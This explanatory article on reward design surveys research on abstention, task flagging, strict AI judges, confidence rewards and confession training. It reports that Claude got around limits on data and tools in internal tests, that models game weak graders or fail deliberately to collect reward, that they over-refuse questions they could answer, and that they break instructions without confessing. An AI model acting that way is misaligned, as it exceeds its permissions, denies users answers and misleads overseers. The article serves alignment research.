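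Models also fail to stop at restrictions outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the company's cases into four categories, two of which involve Claude getting around a limit on data or on one of its tools. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access protects outside websites during evaluations, but it doesn't teach a model to stop at a restriction.

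### What a flag should earn

A developer training models to flag faulty tasks has to decide how much to reward a flag. Suppose a working solution earns 1 point and a failed one earns nothing. A task has a 10% chance of being faulty, and the model would solve a sound version 40% of the time. Trying earns 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 points on average. If every flag earns 0.5 points, the model earns more by flagging, even though the task is probably sound.

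If a flag earns 0.5 only when a reviewer confirms the fault, flagging this task is worth 0.05 points on average, and the model should try to solve it. If the chance of a fault were 90%, flagging would be worth 0.45 and trying 0.04. Checking flags therefore removes most of the reward for evasion while still rewarding a justified stop, but it requires a reviewer.

A report can earn too much reward even when it is checked. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to judge whether programs were correct. A model received a fixed reward, without any check, for calling a program correct, and a larger reward for calling it buggy, but only if it supplied an input on which the program failed.

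When a confirmed bug earned a little under three times the fixed reward, the models recognised correct programs about as often after training as before. When it earned a little over four times the fixed reward, the share of correct programs that they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. False bug reports earned nothing, but training on the buggy programs made the models more likely to answer "buggy" in general. Each model had only one training run at each reward level.

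### Training with a penalty for errors

A hard question has no fault to confirm, so a developer can't check "I don't know" in the same way. One alternative is to penalise wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether stating a penalty in the prompt was enough. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, allowed them to abstain, and set penalties of 1 to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of the questions wrong, and higher penalties made little difference.

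The researchers then used the same scoring rule in training, with a penalty of L for each wrong answer. They call this method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on difficult mathematics problems, using a different value of L for each version. The last two columns of the table show how many points each version would score per 100 problems, calculated from the published rates.

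| Penalty in training (L) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Compared with the version trained without a penalty, the most cautious version made about 9 fewer errors per 100 problems but also gave about 26 fewer right answers. Losing about three right answers to avoid one error is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is 10 points, but not if it is 1. Whether a given rate of abstention is too high therefore depends on how serious errors are in a particular use.

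The models also learned to abstain selectively. A smaller Qwen model was trained on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With penalties of 1 to 5, it abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, and its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%. A model that was only evading work would have abstained about equally on both. But with a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

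Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it adjusted only weakly. A developer may therefore need a separate model for each level of risk. These models can be chained, so that any question the most cautious model declines goes to a less cautious one, and so on. On the mathematics problems, this chain got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. But the last model almost never abstains, so the chain loses most of the protection against errors that abstention provided.

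### When a penalty ends all answering

Bottman and Oblomkov's work helps explain why a large penalty can make a model abstain on everything. They apply the rule behind the confidence threshold to a model's average success rate, p, which gives a break-even penalty of p / (1 − p). Above this penalty, abstaining earns more on average than answering. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so its break-even penalty was about 2.3.

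At the end of training, the model still answered at least 60% of new problems with a penalty of about 2.9, but no more than 3% in either of two runs with a penalty of about 9. A penalty of 9 requires 90% confidence to answer, but a model that could pick out the easiest problems would have kept answering those.

The training algorithm compares several replies to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When a wrong answer is penalised 9 points, an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 2 points on average, while abstaining loses nothing. Training therefore makes abstention more common on most problems, and this can spread to easy ones. Once the model has almost stopped answering, it has few chances to learn which answers would have earned points.

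A model can keep answering under a penalty slightly above break-even because training also improves its answers. If its success rate rises from 70% to 75%, its break-even penalty rises from 2.3 to 3, and answering becomes worthwhile at a penalty of 2.9. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the model has to improve before it stops answering.

They tested this idea on a logic task in which the safe choice was an unproved claim rather than "I don't know". In one condition, the reward for attempting a proof depended on whether the proof was valid. In the other, the reward was random with the same initial average, so better proofs earned nothing extra. When the setup initially favoured the safe choice, five of the nine runs with rewards based on validity kept making honest attempts, while all nine runs with random rewards ended up making the safe claim.

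A developer could therefore begin with a low penalty and raise it as the model improves. A similar schedule worked on the logic task. Models that began with generous rewards for valid proofs still gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of problems after the reward was lowered. For models trained at the lower reward from the start, that share dropped to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to no more than 47%. The researchers did not test such a schedule on abstention.

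### How a strict judge removed a category

The mathematics and logic experiments used answers that a program could check. When no answer key exists, developers often use an AI judge, whose errors can teach a model to refuse a whole category of questions.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. If the grader is accurate, answering therefore has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

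One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated the probability that each answer was correct. At its normal setting, it accepted 70% to 80% of the answers, including many wrong ones, so the models learned to answer everything. The researchers then raised the required probability until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, which put the cutoff at 0.98. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so this correct answer received no reward.

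Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that did not appear in the training questions. After training, it refused to give 98% of them. It still gave the capitals of present-day countries such as Kazakhstan.

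Llama could still answer most of the questions it had refused. When the researchers prevented it from producing the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of those cases.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With a list that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the new former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. With a stricter list, rejecting four of the 12 raised the refusal rate from 31% to 85%.

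Llama also learned a sharper distinction than the judge had made. At its strict setting, the judge OLMo rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to name 89% of the former-state capitals it had known but only 5% of the present-day ones.

### Why the usual measures miss the loss

The table shows how Llama scored when trained with different graders on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. The score is the average reward on new questions, recalculated using the correct answers and multiplied by 100.

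| Grader | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, normal setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Llama's own vote | 82.9 | 11% |

The strictest settings clearly lowered the score, but a developer would need an answer key to calculate it. Accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the lost category either. Yue and Vance compared models trained by strict judges with models that abstained equally often but were trained on random rejections. The two groups refused almost the same number of questions they could have answered, 25.5 and 26.6 per 100, but the judges' models concentrated their refusals on certain subjects.

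The failure was harder to spot at a more moderate setting. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored about as well as at the normal setting and gave only a third as many wrong answers. A developer would probably have been pleased with this result, even though Llama now refused to name 42% of the former-state capitals it had known.

Combining judges did not help. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The two models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

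An answer key can cause over-abstention too. On NQ-open, a set of Google search questions, the key marked 37% to 39% of correct answers wrong because they did not match its short reference answers. These errors affected all kinds of question, so the models learned to refuse more generally. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and in four of six runs Qwen answered "I don't know" to everything.

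Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge before training. A developer can collect the untrained model's most consistent answers, have the judge score them, and look for subjects in which it rejects most of them. After training, the developer should break down refusals by subject. Blocking "I don't know" also shows whether the model could have answered, which is rarely clear from a single refusal.

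The research covers small models and short factual questions. In one attempt to reproduce the effect on a different refusal task, the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs with longer, open-ended replies.

### Letting the model grade itself

Yue and Vance's remedy doesn't use a judge. Before training, the model answers each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agree, that answer is treated as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward. For example, if 25 of the 32 answers are "Vienna", the model earns 1 point for "Vienna" during training. If the most common answer appears only 12 times, every answer earns zero and "I don't know" earns 0.5.

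This method scored an average of only 0.2 points below training with the answer key across six combinations of model and question set. Qwen refused 9% and Llama 11% of the questions about former-state capitals that they had previously been able to answer, far fewer than with the strict Qwen judge.

A grader with no outside knowledge could do so well because training mainly taught the models when to rely on their own confidence, which the agreement among their answers already measured. Even graders that knew the right answers improved only about one answer in 100 on new questions.

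The method's weakness is that a model can agree with itself and be wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen was right only half the time even when 29 of its 32 answers agreed. With the cut-off at 20, the method rewarded many confident errors, so Qwen learned to answer nearly everything and scored 3.4 points below the version trained with the answer key. A cut-off of 27 removed this gap. To choose the cut-off, a developer needs some questions with known answers.

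A strong judge still works better than the model's own vote where one is available. Scores were 2.0 points higher on average with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, and 3.1 points higher with a judge that could see the correct answers. Neither judge taught the models to refuse questions about the former-state capitals.

### Confidence rewards that pay for failure

Some developers reward a model for stating its confidence accurately instead of making it choose between answering and abstaining. This can create another reason for evasion, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, explain. Suppose the reward is the negative square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and honestly states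 0.7 expects

0.7 × −(0.3²) + 0.3 × −(0.7²) = −0.21

If the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of zero, it loses nothing. The same is true if it abstains and the grader counts that as a wrong answer. The reward therefore encourages the model to fail on purpose, since it can predict such failures perfectly.

Adding 1 point for a correct answer solves the problem. The honest attempt now earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while deliberate failure still earns zero. An honest attempt with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so a better chance of being right always increases the expected reward.

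The problem returns if the reward gives too much weight to accurate confidence. If the weight on the squared gap is doubled, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so it would again do better by failing deliberately. Tan and colleagues found in experiments that models could exploit badly designed rewards on some questions, while rewards that met their conditions were resistant to this.

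### Rewarding confessions separately

A model that should have stopped but didn't can still admit it afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to let models do this without any penalty. After giving its main answer, the model receives a further instruction to write a report in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

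A separate reward model scores only the honesty and completeness of this report. Its score never changes the reward for the main answer, so the method avoids the usual penalty for expressing doubt. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare the method to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in for a reward and still keep what it earned by misbehaving.

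OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations that went unconfessed could be higher. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

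The separation also helped when the grader was weak. OpenAI deliberately trained models with a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The models learned to exploit the grader in their main answers, which became less accurate, but their confessions became more accurate. By the end of training, they confessed in nearly every case where they had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one.

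Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error the model had not noticed. A model that wrongly believes its answer is correct will not confess, so this method can't replace good estimates of confidence. The experiments were small, and OpenAI describes them as a proof of concept.

Confessions reveal misconduct but do not prevent it, because the model keeps any reward it earned by breaking the rules. Deducting points from the main answer after a confession would give the model a reason to hide its violations again. It would be safer to use confessions to find and fix faults in the task or the grader, so that the same misconduct earns nothing in later training, whether or not the model confesses.
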